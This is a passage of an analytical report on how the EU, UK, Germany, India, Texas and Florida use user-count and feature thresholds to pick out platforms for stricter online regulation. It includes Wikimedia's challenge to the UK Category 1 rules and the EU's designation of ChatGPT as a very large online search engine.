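| Rebuttal accepted without investigation | Samsung's browser, Gmail, Outlook, Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Stayed out | 2 to 2.5 months from notification |
| Rebuttal investigated | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Stayed out | About 7 months from notification |
| Rebuttal rejected without investigation | TikTok, Messenger, Marketplace | Designated | About 2 months from notification |
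| Designated below the numbers | AWS, Azure | Designated | Over 12 months from the start of the investigation |

The right of rebuttal seems to have made the tier substantially more accurate. The tier had 23 services at the end of 2025, and without that right it would have had nine more, making it over a third larger. But nobody has independently checked whether those nine should have been left out, and Opera's case may be the first real test.

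Rebuttals have caused very little delay. The Commission rejected the arguments for TikTok and Messenger within the normal period for designation, so the rebuttals did not delay the duties. The longer investigations delayed no duties either, because none of the four services was designated. A firm with a weak case would still gain from an investigation, because no duties apply to the service during the investigation. The best argument for keeping the high standard of proof is that it limits how often this happens.

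Speed may also have contributed to the Commission's error over Marketplace. Meta announced its new limits on Marketplace in its notification, nine weeks before the Commission's decision. The Commission misjudged which facts counted and lost in court nearly three years later. An investigation of a few months could have established how many businesses were still selling on Marketplace. Biondi's reading of Article 3(5) would not have guaranteed an investigation, because it helps only firms that have already met the high standard.

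The investigations of AWS and Azure took about six times as long as a designation based on the quantitative thresholds, because no presumption applied. That delay seems acceptable for two services that have led their market for almost two decades, but it would matter much more for a service that doubles its users every year.

If the DSA had a right of rebuttal, Wikipedia could have argued in 2023 that it does not pose the risks of a social network driven by advertising. But Pornhub's owner could have used the same right, which would have given it another decision to challenge in court.

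## The UK register: user numbers combined with features

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 uses thresholds that combine user numbers with features of the service, such as a system that recommends posts, instead of a right of rebuttal like the one in the DMA. A service can therefore have a huge audience and still stay out of the upper tier. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, decides which services meet the conditions and lists them in a public register.

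The Act covers more than 100,000 services, by the government's estimate. All of them must deal with illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also protect children from harmful material. The register adds duties for a few dozen services.

### The three categories

The UK Government's regulations of February 2025 set the thresholds. Categories 1 and 2B are for "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what other users post.

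| Category | Average monthly UK users | Features | Entries, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first route | Over 34 million | Recommender system | 11 by either route |
| 1, second route | Over 7 million | Recommender system, and a way for users to forward or share posts | |
| 2A (search engines) | Over 7 million | None, but certain specialist search engines are exempt | 4 |
| 2B | Over 3 million | Direct messages between users | 24 |

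An active user is anyone in the UK who has accessed the relevant part of the service. The average covers the six months before Ofcom's assessment begins, or the period since launch if the service is newer. A marketplace that opens with a large existing audience, as Shein's probably did in the EU, could therefore exceed a UK threshold after its first month.

Category 1 services have the heaviest duties. They must let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users, protect journalism and political content, apply their own terms of service consistently and act against fraudulent advertising. Services in all three categories must publish transparency reports and have a policy on what parents can find out about the online activity of a child who has died. Category 2B services have few extra duties beyond these.

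### Why Ofcom added features

The Act required Ofcom to study how "easily, quickly and widely" users' posts spread on a service, and required the minister to consider how user numbers and features affect this. Most public information about the choices that followed comes from Mr Justice Johnson's judgment in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology* (2025), which quotes Ofcom's advice and describes the government's internal papers.

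Ofcom compared recommender systems and six other functions, including forms of livestreaming and sharing, across social media, marketplaces, pornography sites and other services. Two functions stood out: recommender systems, which show posts to people who had not looked for them, and sharing functions, which let users pass posts on. Ofcom concluded that a recommender system alone is enough to spread content widely on a service with a very large audience, but that a smaller service needs both functions to do so. It set the user thresholds for these two cases at about 50% and 10% of the UK population.

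The research supports the choice of features better than the choice of numbers. It found that content spreads further as the audience grows, but Ofcom described the 34 million and 7 million thresholds as its own regulatory judgement.

The recommender condition is also weak because its definition is broad. The regulations define a recommender system as one whose algorithm determines, "or otherwise affects", how users may encounter other people's posts. Read literally, this could include a search box or a list of new pages. In April 2024 a group of mid-sized platforms warned the government that the definition would cover practically any service that organizes content. If almost every service met the condition, the number of users alone would determine which services qualify.

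Officials considered narrowing the definition in several ways, such as exempting charities, exempting services without paid advertising, or counting only recommender systems that are "integral" to a service. They rejected all of these options because they feared creating loopholes and knew little about how different recommender systems work. Ofcom wanted to investigate further but thought it had no power to do so until the first regulations were in force. The government therefore had to write the definition before Ofcom could find out what it would cover.

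### Twenty-eight months from advice to register

Ofcom sent its advice to the government on 29 February 2024 and published the register on 10 July 2026. Ministers and Parliament accounted for the first year of the gap. The Conservative technology secretary was unhappy that Category 1 would probably include Amazon but not Pornhub, and that it left out small but risky services. Officials replied that Category 1 was meant to cover services with a significant influence on public debate, and that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and children. She had accepted their view by 22 May, when the prime minister called a general election.

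The new Labour government had similar doubts. Baroness Jones, a junior minister, was concerned about Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay. She agreed to Ofcom's proposals "reluctantly" on 31 July, writing that the Act left ministers little discretion. The new technology secretary approved them in September, and the regulations came into force on 27 February 2025.

Ofcom then expected to publish the register that summer. Slaughter and May attributes the delay to a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, the US charity that hosts Wikipedia. But the court heard the case quickly and dismissed it on 11 August 2025, and the register came out eleven months later. In its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025), Ofcom explains that, after considering the judgment, it added a round in which services could comment on its provisional decisions. This was probably sensible, because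 the judge had pointed out that services could challenge each decision in court.

The extra duties did not all take effect when Ofcom published the register. Ofcom is still consulting on most of the Category 1 duties and plans to publish its final policies by mid-2027. The EU was much faster, and its first extra duties applied about six months after the first user numbers were published. The UK was slower partly because its thresholds also depend on features, so Ofcom had to ask each provider how its service works as well as how many people use it. But most of the difference seems to come from the number of steps in the Act, which required research, advice, regulations, a register and then codes of practice.

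### Wikimedia's challenge

Wikimedia and a volunteer Wikipedia editor asked the High Court to strike down the Category 1 conditions. Their main argument was that the conditions were meant for services where anonymous posts go viral but were broad enough to include an encyclopedia. About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month, far above the 7 million threshold. It is debatable whether Wikipedia has a recommender system. One candidate was the New Pages Feed, which sorts new articles for volunteers to check. It uses algorithms and affects how people encounter articles, but most readers never see it, and its purpose is to stop poor content from spreading.

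The government did not dispute Wikimedia's evidence that Wikipedia is low-risk. Volunteers typically remove content that breaks the site's rules within about a minute. In 2024 Wikimedia received 664 takedown requests across all its projects and had to comply with four, while TikTok removed 63,723 items after reports of illegal content.

Wikimedia's greatest concern was the rule on unverified users. A Category 1 service must let any adult user filter out posts by people who have not verified their identity. On a social network this hides some posts, but a Wikipedia article is the work of many people. The article on Queen Elizabeth II has had over 18,000 edits, and eleven people wrote its first sentence. Removing the unverified contributions would leave text that makes no sense.

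Wikimedia said that, to stay out of Category 1, it might have to block UK readers once a monthly limit was reached, which would exclude about three quarters of them. This would have been a real reduction in size, whereas firms near a size threshold are usually suspected of adjusting their counts. Wikimedia was making a case in court and never had to carry out the plan, so this shows only that it took the option seriously.

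The judge rejected all four grounds of the challenge:

- **Failure to consider how content spreads.** Wikimedia argued that the minister had ignored features that play only a minor part in a service. The judge held that the Act requires only a general assessment, not a study of every way a feature might work, and that the minister knew that Wikipedia might be an "outlier".
- **Irrationality.** The judge accepted that the conditions were imperfect and might include services where nothing goes viral. But a broad rule can be lawful even if it is over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and nobody had suggested a fully worked-out alternative.
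- **Human rights.** Only a victim of a breach can bring a human rights claim. Wikimedia told the court that Wikipedia was "likely" to be in Category 1, but it had told Ofcom the opposite and did not ask the court to decide. The judge therefore held that it had not shown it was a victim.
- **Equal treatment.** Wikimedia objected to being treated like a profit-making social network. The judge found no evidence that only profit-making companies pose risks to public debate.

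On the irrationality claim, the judge accepted Wikimedia's point that fixed rules usually make sense when officials have thousands of cases to decide, whereas Category 1 would have fewer than 20 services. Ofcom could have assessed each one individually. But Parliament had chosen thresholds, and the judge could not overrule that choice. The ruling is therefore not evidence that the thresholds are well chosen, and neither is the ruling on Zalando's challenge to the DSA.

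Wikimedia also argued that a user count should reflect how long people stay. It estimated that a Wikipedia user spends about 18 minutes a month on the site, compared with 32 hours on the sites of Meta and Alphabet. Weighted by time, Wikipedia's 26 million users would equal about 240,000 users of those sites. The judge was not persuaded, because there was no clear evidence that time spent on a service makes its content spread further, and officials thought time would be hard to measure. That seems right for a law about how content spreads, but a law about compulsive use would have more reason to count hours.

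The judge left Wikimedia several ways to avoid Category 1. Ofcom has to interpret the regulations compatibly with human rights as far as possible. It could, for example, decide that volunteer moderators are not "users", or that a recommender system has to serve users in general. If Ofcom got this wrong, Wikimedia could return to court. If the regulations did cover Wikipedia and made its work impossible, the minister might have to amend them or grant an exemption. The judge said that the ruling gave no "green light" to rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. Wikimedia decided in September 2025 not to appeal.

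### Wikipedia and the list of emerging services

According to PPC Land (2026), Ofcom told Wikimedia on 10 July 2026 that Wikipedia did not currently meet the Category 1 conditions but would be on a watch list. This is the list of "emerging" Category 1 services in Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*, which imposes no extra duties. A service goes on the list if it has at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1, in one of two ways:

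1. It has at least 25.5 million UK users, whatever its features.
2. It has at least 5.25 million UK users, a recommender system and a sharing function.

The list has four services. Wikipedia, iMessage and Messenger qualify by size, and Threads, Meta's rival to X, qualifies by the second route.

Ofcom has not published its reasoning on Wikipedia, but part of it can be inferred from the list. Wikipedia has more than three times the 7 million users that the second Category 1 route requires, so Ofcom must have found that it lacks a recommender system, a sharing function or both. If it has a recommender system but no sharing function, it would enter Category 1 on reaching 34 million users. If it has no recommender system, it would stay out at any size unless it added one. Wikimedia still describes Category 1 as an ongoing threat.

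Without the feature criteria, a threshold of 7 million users would have put Wikipedia, iMessage and Messenger in Category 1 beside Quora and Pinterest. The result for Wikipedia also depended on how Ofcom interpreted the regulations, after a court had warned it to be careful. A smaller service with the same problem might not have been able to afford a court case.

The list also allows a rare check for bunching, because it shows which services are just below a threshold. If firms were holding their user numbers under 7 million, several services with both features should have between 5.25 million and 7 million users. Only Threads is in that range, compared with 11 services in Category 1. This is some evidence against bunching, but most of the duties have not started, so firms have had little reason to avoid them. The check would also miss a service with 20 million users that removed its sharing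 function, because it would disappear from both lists.

### Who is on the register

The 11 services in Category 1 are Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. Ofcom had predicted 12 to 16. None is an obvious mistake, though WhatsApp is mainly a messaging service. The EU counts only its Channels feature, but the UK register lists WhatsApp without limiting the entry to one feature. In Category 2A, which also includes Google Search and Bing, the register does limit two entries to one feature, ChatGPT's search function and a search tool on Facebook.

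Category 2B is much more mixed. It includes three pornography sites (Pornhub, xHamster and XVideos), the chat service Discord and several gaming services, but also the parenting forum Mumsnet, the exercise-tracking app Strava, the car sales site Autotrader, the food delivery service Uber Eats and the lyrics site Genius. All of them have more than 3 million UK users and offer private messaging. The regulations treat a buyer's message to a car dealer and an adult's message to a child on a gaming service as uses of the same feature.

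Parliament based Category 2B on the risk of harm from illegal content and content harmful to children, but Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the thresholds depend only on user numbers and features. Autotrader's inclusion looks too broad, but the added burden is modest because Category 2B has the lightest extra duties. Putting it in Category 1 would have been much harder to defend.

Of the four services that worried Baroness Jones in 2024, only eBay was on the July register, in Category 2B. Google Maps, Google Photos and Amazon were absent, as was LinkedIn. Ofcom says it is still assessing a limited number of services, which it hasn't named, and will update the register when it finishes. It plans to publish its decisions on the services it included but has not promised to do so for those it left out. The register gives no user numbers.

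Telegram is the most surprising absence from the register. It has direct messages, so it would need only 3 million UK users to be in Category 2B. It told the EU in 2024 that about 9% of the population there used it, and the same share of the UK would be about 6 million people. Telegram may be less popular in the UK, but its absence seems at least as likely to be due to an unfinished assessment as to a low user count.

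Ofcom is investigating Telegram even though it is not on the register. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram and its compliance with duties* (2026), the regulator opened a case on 21 April into whether Telegram does enough to keep child sexual abuse material off its service. The case rests on duties that apply to every user-to-user service. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked.

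### The dispute over small, risky services

The register leaves out small services, however dangerous they are. Many members of Parliament thought they had prevented this with a 2023 amendment by Baroness Morgan. The original bill required conditions on both user numbers and features, but the amendment allowed a threshold based on features alone. Its supporters had suicide forums and hate sites in mind. Ofcom nevertheless recommended a minimum number of users in every category, and the government agreed.

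MPs objected strongly in a committee debate on 4 February 2025 (Hansard, 2025). Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party wanted every service with livestreaming in Category 1, because abusers use livestreams to obtain images from children. She compared small harmful sites to piercing studios, which have to follow hygiene rules even though few people visit them. Sir Jeremy Wright, a Conservative, warned that people would move harmful content to smaller sites to escape the rules. He added that only the Category 1 duties protect adults from harmful but legal material.

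The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government did not have the power to include small services, because the Act bases Category 1 on how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Vallance (2025), the science minister, had made the same point in a letter correcting his earlier statement that Category 1 was for large sites, as had the technology secretary in a written statement in December 2024. Wright had disputed this argument earlier in the debate, saying that the minister has to take the spread of content into account but may also consider other factors.

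Wright's reading of the text seems better, and Clark herself had said that the amendment allowed thresholds based on features alone. But a forum with 5,000 members can hardly spread content widely, so a condition that put it in Category 1 would have been hard to justify under the Act. Category 2B doesn't raise this problem because its test is the risk of harm, but the regulations still set a minimum of 3 million users for it.

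The Commons approved the regulations on 12 February by 320 votes to 178 (Beyond the Vote, 2025). On 24 February the Lords voted by 86 to 55 for a motion regretting that the regulations left out small, high-risk platforms (UK Parliament, record of the vote, 2025). The motion called on the government to withdraw the regulations, but the government made them two days later.

The government and Ofcom reply that small services still have the basic duties, and that Ofcom has a taskforce for the risky ones. One case suggests that this can work. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that it had fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for lacking age checks, and that the site had introduced them. But enforcement is patchy. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes a report on the political blog Guido Fawkes that Ofcom's chief executive told MPs in October that firms had paid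 only two of the eleven fines under the Act. Four of the non-paying sites had blocked UK visitors, and three were still running unchanged.

This weakens the case for putting such sites in the upper tier. A foreign forum that ignores a fine for hosting illegal content would probably ignore an order to publish a transparency report. The Category 1 filters would not help much either, since people visit a suicide forum to find the content that a filter would hide. Blackman's best argument was that parents and teachers who had never heard of 4chan would learn about it from the register, which would not require the site's cooperation. But a separate list of dangerous sites could inform them without imposing the Category 1 duties.

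An MP in the same debate pointed out that a platform could drop some of its users to get below a threshold. Deleting dormant accounts would not work, because the UK counts people who access a service, whereas India counts accounts.

### Appeals

A service can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, within one month of receiving Ofcom's decision. RPC's *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* notes that the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether Ofcom acted lawfully rather than deciding the matter afresh. The extra duties are suspended until the appeal ends. A service on the emerging list has none of these duties to suspend, and has three months to seek judicial review in the High Court.

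The UK's suspension rule is far more generous to services than the EU's. Pornhub has had to follow the DSA's extra duties throughout its court case, whereas a UK appeal of the same length would have postponed such duties for more than two and a half years. An appeal is also fairly cheap, because services that lose will not generally have to pay Ofcom's costs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Costs rules stand for Online Safety Act appeals*.

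No service has been publicly reported to have appealed against its place on the register, and the one-month deadline for appealing the July decisions has long passed. Large platforms have sued Ofcom over other matters, though. Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court case over Ofcom's demands for data, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reported on 30 October. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* covers a separate case about how Ofcom calculates maximum fines.

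The most likely explanation is timing. Most of the Category 1 duties had not begun in the summer of 2026, so suspending them would have benefited a service very little. Many of the services on the register are also far above their thresholds and would have had little to dispute. A service that Ofcom adds after mid-2027 will have a stronger incentive to appeal, because an appeal could postpone duties already in force for its competitors.

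Services that missed the deadline can still ask Ofcom to remove them if the service or the regulations have changed. The Tribunal Procedure Committee, which writes the tribunal's rules, lists a refusal to remove a service from Category 1 among the decisions that can be appealed. Unlike the DSA, the UK rules do not require a service to spend a full year below the threshold before removal, so a service whose six-month average falls below the threshold could leave sooner.

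## Germany, Texas and Florida, and the mismatch between countries

Germany set a size threshold for social networks before India, the EU or the UK did. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) applied its main duties only to networks with at least 2 million registered users in Germany, about 2.4% of the population. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restrict how large platforms moderate posts. Platforms challenged both laws on free speech grounds under the First Amendment, arguing in part that a size threshold can single out speakers the legislature dislikes.

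### Germany's 2 million registered users

The German parliament acted because networks were leaving up criminal posts, such as incitement to hatred, after users had reported them. A federal government evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2020) cites tests by a youth protection agency in which YouTube removed 90% of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Twitter, which removed the smallest share, also had the smallest audience of the three.

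The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) required a network above the threshold to give users an easy way to report posts, and to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours and most other illegal ones within seven days. If the network received more than 100 complaints a year, it also had to publish a report on them every six months. A network that crossed the threshold after the act took effect had three months to set up its complaints procedure, a grace period that India's rules lack.

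The number of users was only part of the test. The law covered profit-making platforms where users can share any kind of content, and it excluded those designed for "individual communication" or for "the dissemination of specific content". It therefore did not cover a nonprofit encyclopedia of any size. Bavaria's state government objected that the law also left out pornography sites, although child abuse images and revenge porn circulate on some of them.

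The threshold covered about as many networks as the government had expected. In the draft sent to the European Commission, the government estimated that no more than ten would have to publish reports, at about €50,000 a report. Friehe (2020) headed the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law. His written evidence to parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020*, lists ten networks that had published reports for 2018 or 2019: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Google+, TikTok, Reddit, SoundCloud, the petition site Change.org and Jodel, a German app for anonymous local posts. Some of them may have reported voluntarily.

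The office could rarely prove how many registered users a network had. Networks published figures for active or logged-in users, without a separate number for Germany. The office could consult only public and secondary sources, which often contradicted each other, so it usually had to rely on circumstantial evidence. *Caught in the net(work)* (2018), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, had warned that the law gave networks a reason to delete inactive accounts to stay below 2 million users. The office would have had trouble detecting such deletions.

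### Facebook's fines and Telegram's

By the end of May 2020 the office had opened about 1,440 cases and issued one fine, of €2 million, against Facebook in July 2019. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) reports that it was the first under the law. Facebook had reported only the complaints it received through a special form, which was hard to find. *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* (Holznagel, 2023) cites a news report that Facebook eventually paid €5 million in fines. Holznagel, a judge who helped draft the law as a ministry official, thinks the major platforms on the whole made substantial efforts to comply.

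Telegram was the hard case because of the kind of service it offers, not its number of users. It carries private chats, which are individual communication, but also public channels and groups with thousands of members. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2020), questioned whether the law covered such groups. Bavaria's justice minister wanted an amendment to remove the doubt. The federal government, the Bundesregierung, replied in 2022 that the law already covered messengers with public channels and groups.

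In October 2022 the Federal Office of Justice fined Telegram €5.125 million for having no reporting channel and no representative in Germany. Only the duty to have a reporting channel depended on size. The office had tried to reach the company through diplomatic mail to the United Arab Emirates before announcing the fines in the official gazette. heise online's *Wrong recipient* reports that a Bonn court overturned them in January 2026 because they named the wrong company. The office had fined Telegram FZ-LLC, which app stores list as the provider, but the court found that Telegram Messenger Inc. almost certainly ran the service, so it did not have to decide whether the law covered Telegram. The prosecutors could still appeal.

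### How the DSA replaced the NetzDG

In March 2024 the Bundestag passed a companion law to the DSA that displaced most of the NetzDG, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2024), and the repeal followed in May. Under what remains of the NetzDG, networks based outside the EU must name someone in Germany who can receive court papers (Federal Office of Justice, *Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks*).

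Six of the ten networks that published reports are now in the DSA's upper tier: Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Change.org, Jodel and SoundCloud are not, and Google+ closed in 2019. German users can still report illegal content on the networks outside that tier, because the DSA requires every hosting service to accept such reports, whatever its size. Germany had required this only of large networks, but it also set a 24-hour deadline, which the DSA does not.

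EU law had already limited what Germany could do alone. Under the country-of-origin principle, an online service mainly follows the law of the member state where it is based, which for many American platforms is Ireland. In 2021 Germany added duties to report serious crimes to the police and to let users appeal against moderation decisions. Google, Meta, TikTok and Twitter challenged these duties under the country-of-origin principle and, Holznagel writes, largely won. A member state therefore has little room to set its own threshold.

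### The Texas and Florida thresholds

Germany wanted platforms to remove more posts, whereas Texas and Florida wanted them to remove fewer. Texas's HB 20 applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million active users in the United States in a calendar month. These platforms may not remove or demote a post because of the viewpoint it expresses, and they must publish transparency reports and run a complaints system.

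Florida's SB 7072 applies to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly participants worldwide. It forbids them to ban candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day. Goldman and Miers advise legislators to cover only firms that exceed every threshold, but Florida's law can cover a company based on revenue alone.

Florida also exempted any company that owned a theme park in the state with at least 25 acres and a million visitors a year. This exemption, itself based on a size threshold, clearly benefited Disney. The legislature repealed it in April 2022, after Disney criticized a state law restricting lessons on sexual orientation and gender identity.

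### The First Amendment objection

American courts are suspicious of laws that burden some speakers and spare others, because a legislature can use an apparently neutral criterion to target speakers it dislikes. In a leading case, *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, which left only 11 publishers paying in 1974. The owner of the Minneapolis Star and Tribune paid about two thirds of the total. The Court saw no evidence of a bad motive beyond the way the tax worked.

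In *Turner* (1994), a case about rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, the Supreme Court gave legislatures more room by holding that a law may treat some speakers differently if a special characteristic of theirs justifies it. For cable companies, this was their control over which channels reached the home. Courts then apply intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive, rather than strict scrutiny, which few do. But the Court also pointed out that the rules applied to almost all cable systems rather than a select few, which helps the platforms' argument.

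Trial judges blocked both laws in 2021. In June, Judge Robert Hinkle blocked Florida's the day before it was due to take effect, finding that it discriminated among otherwise identical speakers by size and by whether they owned a theme park. In December, Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's, noting that a state senator had tried and failed to lower the threshold to 25 million users so that the law would cover Parler and Gab, two networks popular with conservatives.

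The appeals courts were less troubled by the size thresholds. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, kept most of the state's law blocked because it regarded content moderation as protected expression. But it rejected the argument that covering only some platforms subjected the whole law to strict scrutiny. In September the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's HB 20. It accepted that the largest platforms' market power and network effects (a network becomes more useful as more people join) gave Texas a reason to regulate only them.

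Its lead opinion also likened platforms to common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, which have to serve everyone. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, notes that the Eleventh Circuit rejected the comparison, and argues that the law of common carriage is too incoherent to settle the question. Texas had told the Supreme Court that HB 20 covers only firms with market power similar to a common carrier's. This is a weak defense of a user count, because a platform with 50 million users may compete with several others for the same people. HB 20 gives such a platform no way to show this, whereas the EU's DMA lets a firm contest its gatekeeper status.

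### After *Moody v. NetChoice*

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024, setting aside both appeals court rulings without deciding whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, had challenged the laws as a whole, so the courts should have considered everything the laws covered instead of concentrating on feeds like Facebook's. The majority wondered, for example, whether the laws also applied to Gmail's filters, Etsy's customer reviews, Venmo and Uber. A threshold of 100 million participants doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't define which services count as platforms.

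The majority also wrote that a platform's choices in putting together a feed are expression, and that a state may not interfere with them to correct what it considers bias. That will make HB 20's ban on viewpoint moderation hard to defend for feeds. But the Court did not rule on the size thresholds.

The cases went back to the lower courts, and neither appears to have reached a final judgment. The best clue about size comes from a January 2025 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that banned TikTok by name unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court held that TikTok's scale, together with its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it collects, justified treating it differently, but stressed that the ruling was narrow.

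A size threshold can therefore probably survive in the US if the legislature can explain why large platforms pose a problem that small ones don't. That explanation is much harder to believe from a legislature that exempted Disney and then repealed the exemption during a quarrel with the company.

### Five services under three sets of rules

India, the EU and the UK have put their thresholds into effect. The table compares the status of five services, using the latest count where one is public. The EU figures come mostly from the European Commission's November 2026 list, and the UK statuses come from Ofcom's July register.

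| Service | India | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | On no government list; no count | Upper tier since April 2023; 151.1 million | "Emerging" list, no extra duties; about 26 million, by Wikimedia's count |
| Telegram | Upper tier; no count | Not designated; 41 million, by its own count in early 2024 | Not on the register; no count |
| Roblox | On no government list; no count | Upper tier since August 2026; 46.6 million | Upper tier (Category 1); no count |
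| Reddit | On no government list; no count | Upper tier since August 2026; 57.2 million | Upper tier (Category 1); no count |
| WhatsApp | Upper tier; 530 million, as reported in 2021 | Upper tier since January 2026, for Channels only; 51.7 million | Upper tier (Category 1); no count |

Only WhatsApp is in the upper tier in all three places. Telegram is in it only in India, and Wikipedia only in the EU.

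The levels of the thresholds explain little of the mismatch between countries. Wikipedia has more than enough users for the upper tier in both the EU and the UK, but its features kept it out of the UK's Category 1. Telegram's status depends largely on whether private chats count, as they do in India but not in the EU. In the UK, Ofcom may not have finished its assessment.

The blanks for India are harder to interpret because the country has no register. Even with millions of accounts there, Roblox could fall outside the definition of social media because its main purpose is playing games.

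### What the mismatch costs

If a woman in Munich opened two accounts on a video site years ago, forgot both passwords and now watches a clip there every week without logging in, she probably counted as two registered users under the NetzDG. Under the DSA she counts as one recipient, or two if she watches on both her phone and her laptop and the site can't link the two devices. She counts toward Florida's threshold of 100 million participants but not toward Texas's threshold.

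Firms therefore have to recount the same audience for each law. The figures they already publish for investors seldom help. Meta reported 266 million monthly Facebook users in the United States and Canada combined in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defining and Regulating Online Platforms* (2023), but neither Texas nor Florida counts users that way. This is a minor inconvenience for Meta, which is far above every threshold, but a medium-sized service may need account totals for India, records of who saw what for the EU and an inventory of its features for the UK before it knows whether it has any extra duties.

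The mismatch also affects regulators, who can't easily use each other's numbers. The Federal Office of Justice could not treat active users as registered ones. Ofcom can't estimate a service's British audience from its EU figure without knowing how the service counted. Ofcom also publishes no user numbers that others could use. Without comparable numbers, it is hard to study which threshold design misses the fewest harmful services.

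The usual reply is that a national law's threshold should depend on national reach. This is a good argument for setting thresholds at different levels, and it fits Broughton Micova's concern about platforms that dominate a single country. The NetzDG could have covered an app with 30 million users in Germany and none elsewhere, but that app could not be a VLOP under the DSA.

The argument does not support the Texas or Florida thresholds, because neither is based on the number of users in the state. Texas has about 30 million people, so a network used by every Texan and nobody else would escape HB 20. A network with 100 million users in Brazil would meet Florida's size test if it did business in the state.

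National reach also doesn't justify different definitions of a user. Governments could agree on how to count monthly users, including people without accounts, and still choose their own thresholds. The closest thing to a model for platforms is the DMA's annex on counting users. For AI, California and New York have come closer to a common measure, since both combine training compute with revenue.

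## ChatGPT's designation and user counts in AI law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), which put it in the upper tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Until then, the only VLOSEs were Google Search and Bing. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than twice the threshold of 45 million users. The delay came from the question of whether a chatbot is a search engine.

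### Ten months of debate

OpenAI counts only the people who use ChatGPT's online search features, which look up web pages before the chatbot answers. It reported 11.2 million such users in the EU as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 it reported 120.4 million for the six months to September.

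The six-month average nearly tripled in half a year, growing about 20% a month. If growth had been equally fast a few months earlier, the number of users in a single month would have passed the 45 million threshold around February 2025. OpenAI published its first average above the threshold eight months later. The extra duties apply from January 2027, almost two years after the probable crossing.

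The Commission missed its own target for deciding whether to designate ChatGPT. In February, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish in the first quarter (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). On 21 April, Chandler (2026), in *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*, cited a German newspaper report that the decision was days away. A week later, the Commission was still assessing the service, and OpenAI had raised its user figure to about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). By comparison, the Commission designated Shein, whose category was clear, about two months after Shein reported its user numbers.

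### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject. The full definition, reproduced in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, lets the service return results "in any format". That phrase is the best argument for including ChatGPT, because the results need not be a list of links.

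Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) add in *Between search and platform* that the preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions chatbots that search the web and combine what they find into one answer. Some publishers block OpenAI's crawler, but they can block Google's too, and Google indexes only about 400 billion of the web's trillions of documents. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries.

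The main objection concerns the word "intermediary", which in the DSA means a business that carries or stores other people's information. Google's traditional results point to pages that others wrote, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. Joan Barata, a legal scholar whom Jahangir (2025) interviewed for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the law's categories of intermediary. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers, even if those answers start from a search. But Google now puts AI-written summaries above its links, so this distinction would separate parts of Google Search from each other.

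Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT functions as a search engine even when it doesn't search the web, because it retrieves what it learned from training on much of the internet. This argument is less convincing because a model that answers only from its training doesn't search websites, and the DSA's definition of an active recipient of a search engine refers to information that the service has indexed.

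The Commission could also have treated ChatGPT as a platform, like a social network, because users can build customized versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs, and share them. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* warns that the platform label would have suggested that a chatbot's answers are other people's content, which could have given OpenAI safe harbour for them. That danger seems smaller than the article suggests, because safe harbour covers information that a user supplied. A court could grant it for the instructions someone wrote for a custom GPT and still refuse it for the model's answers.

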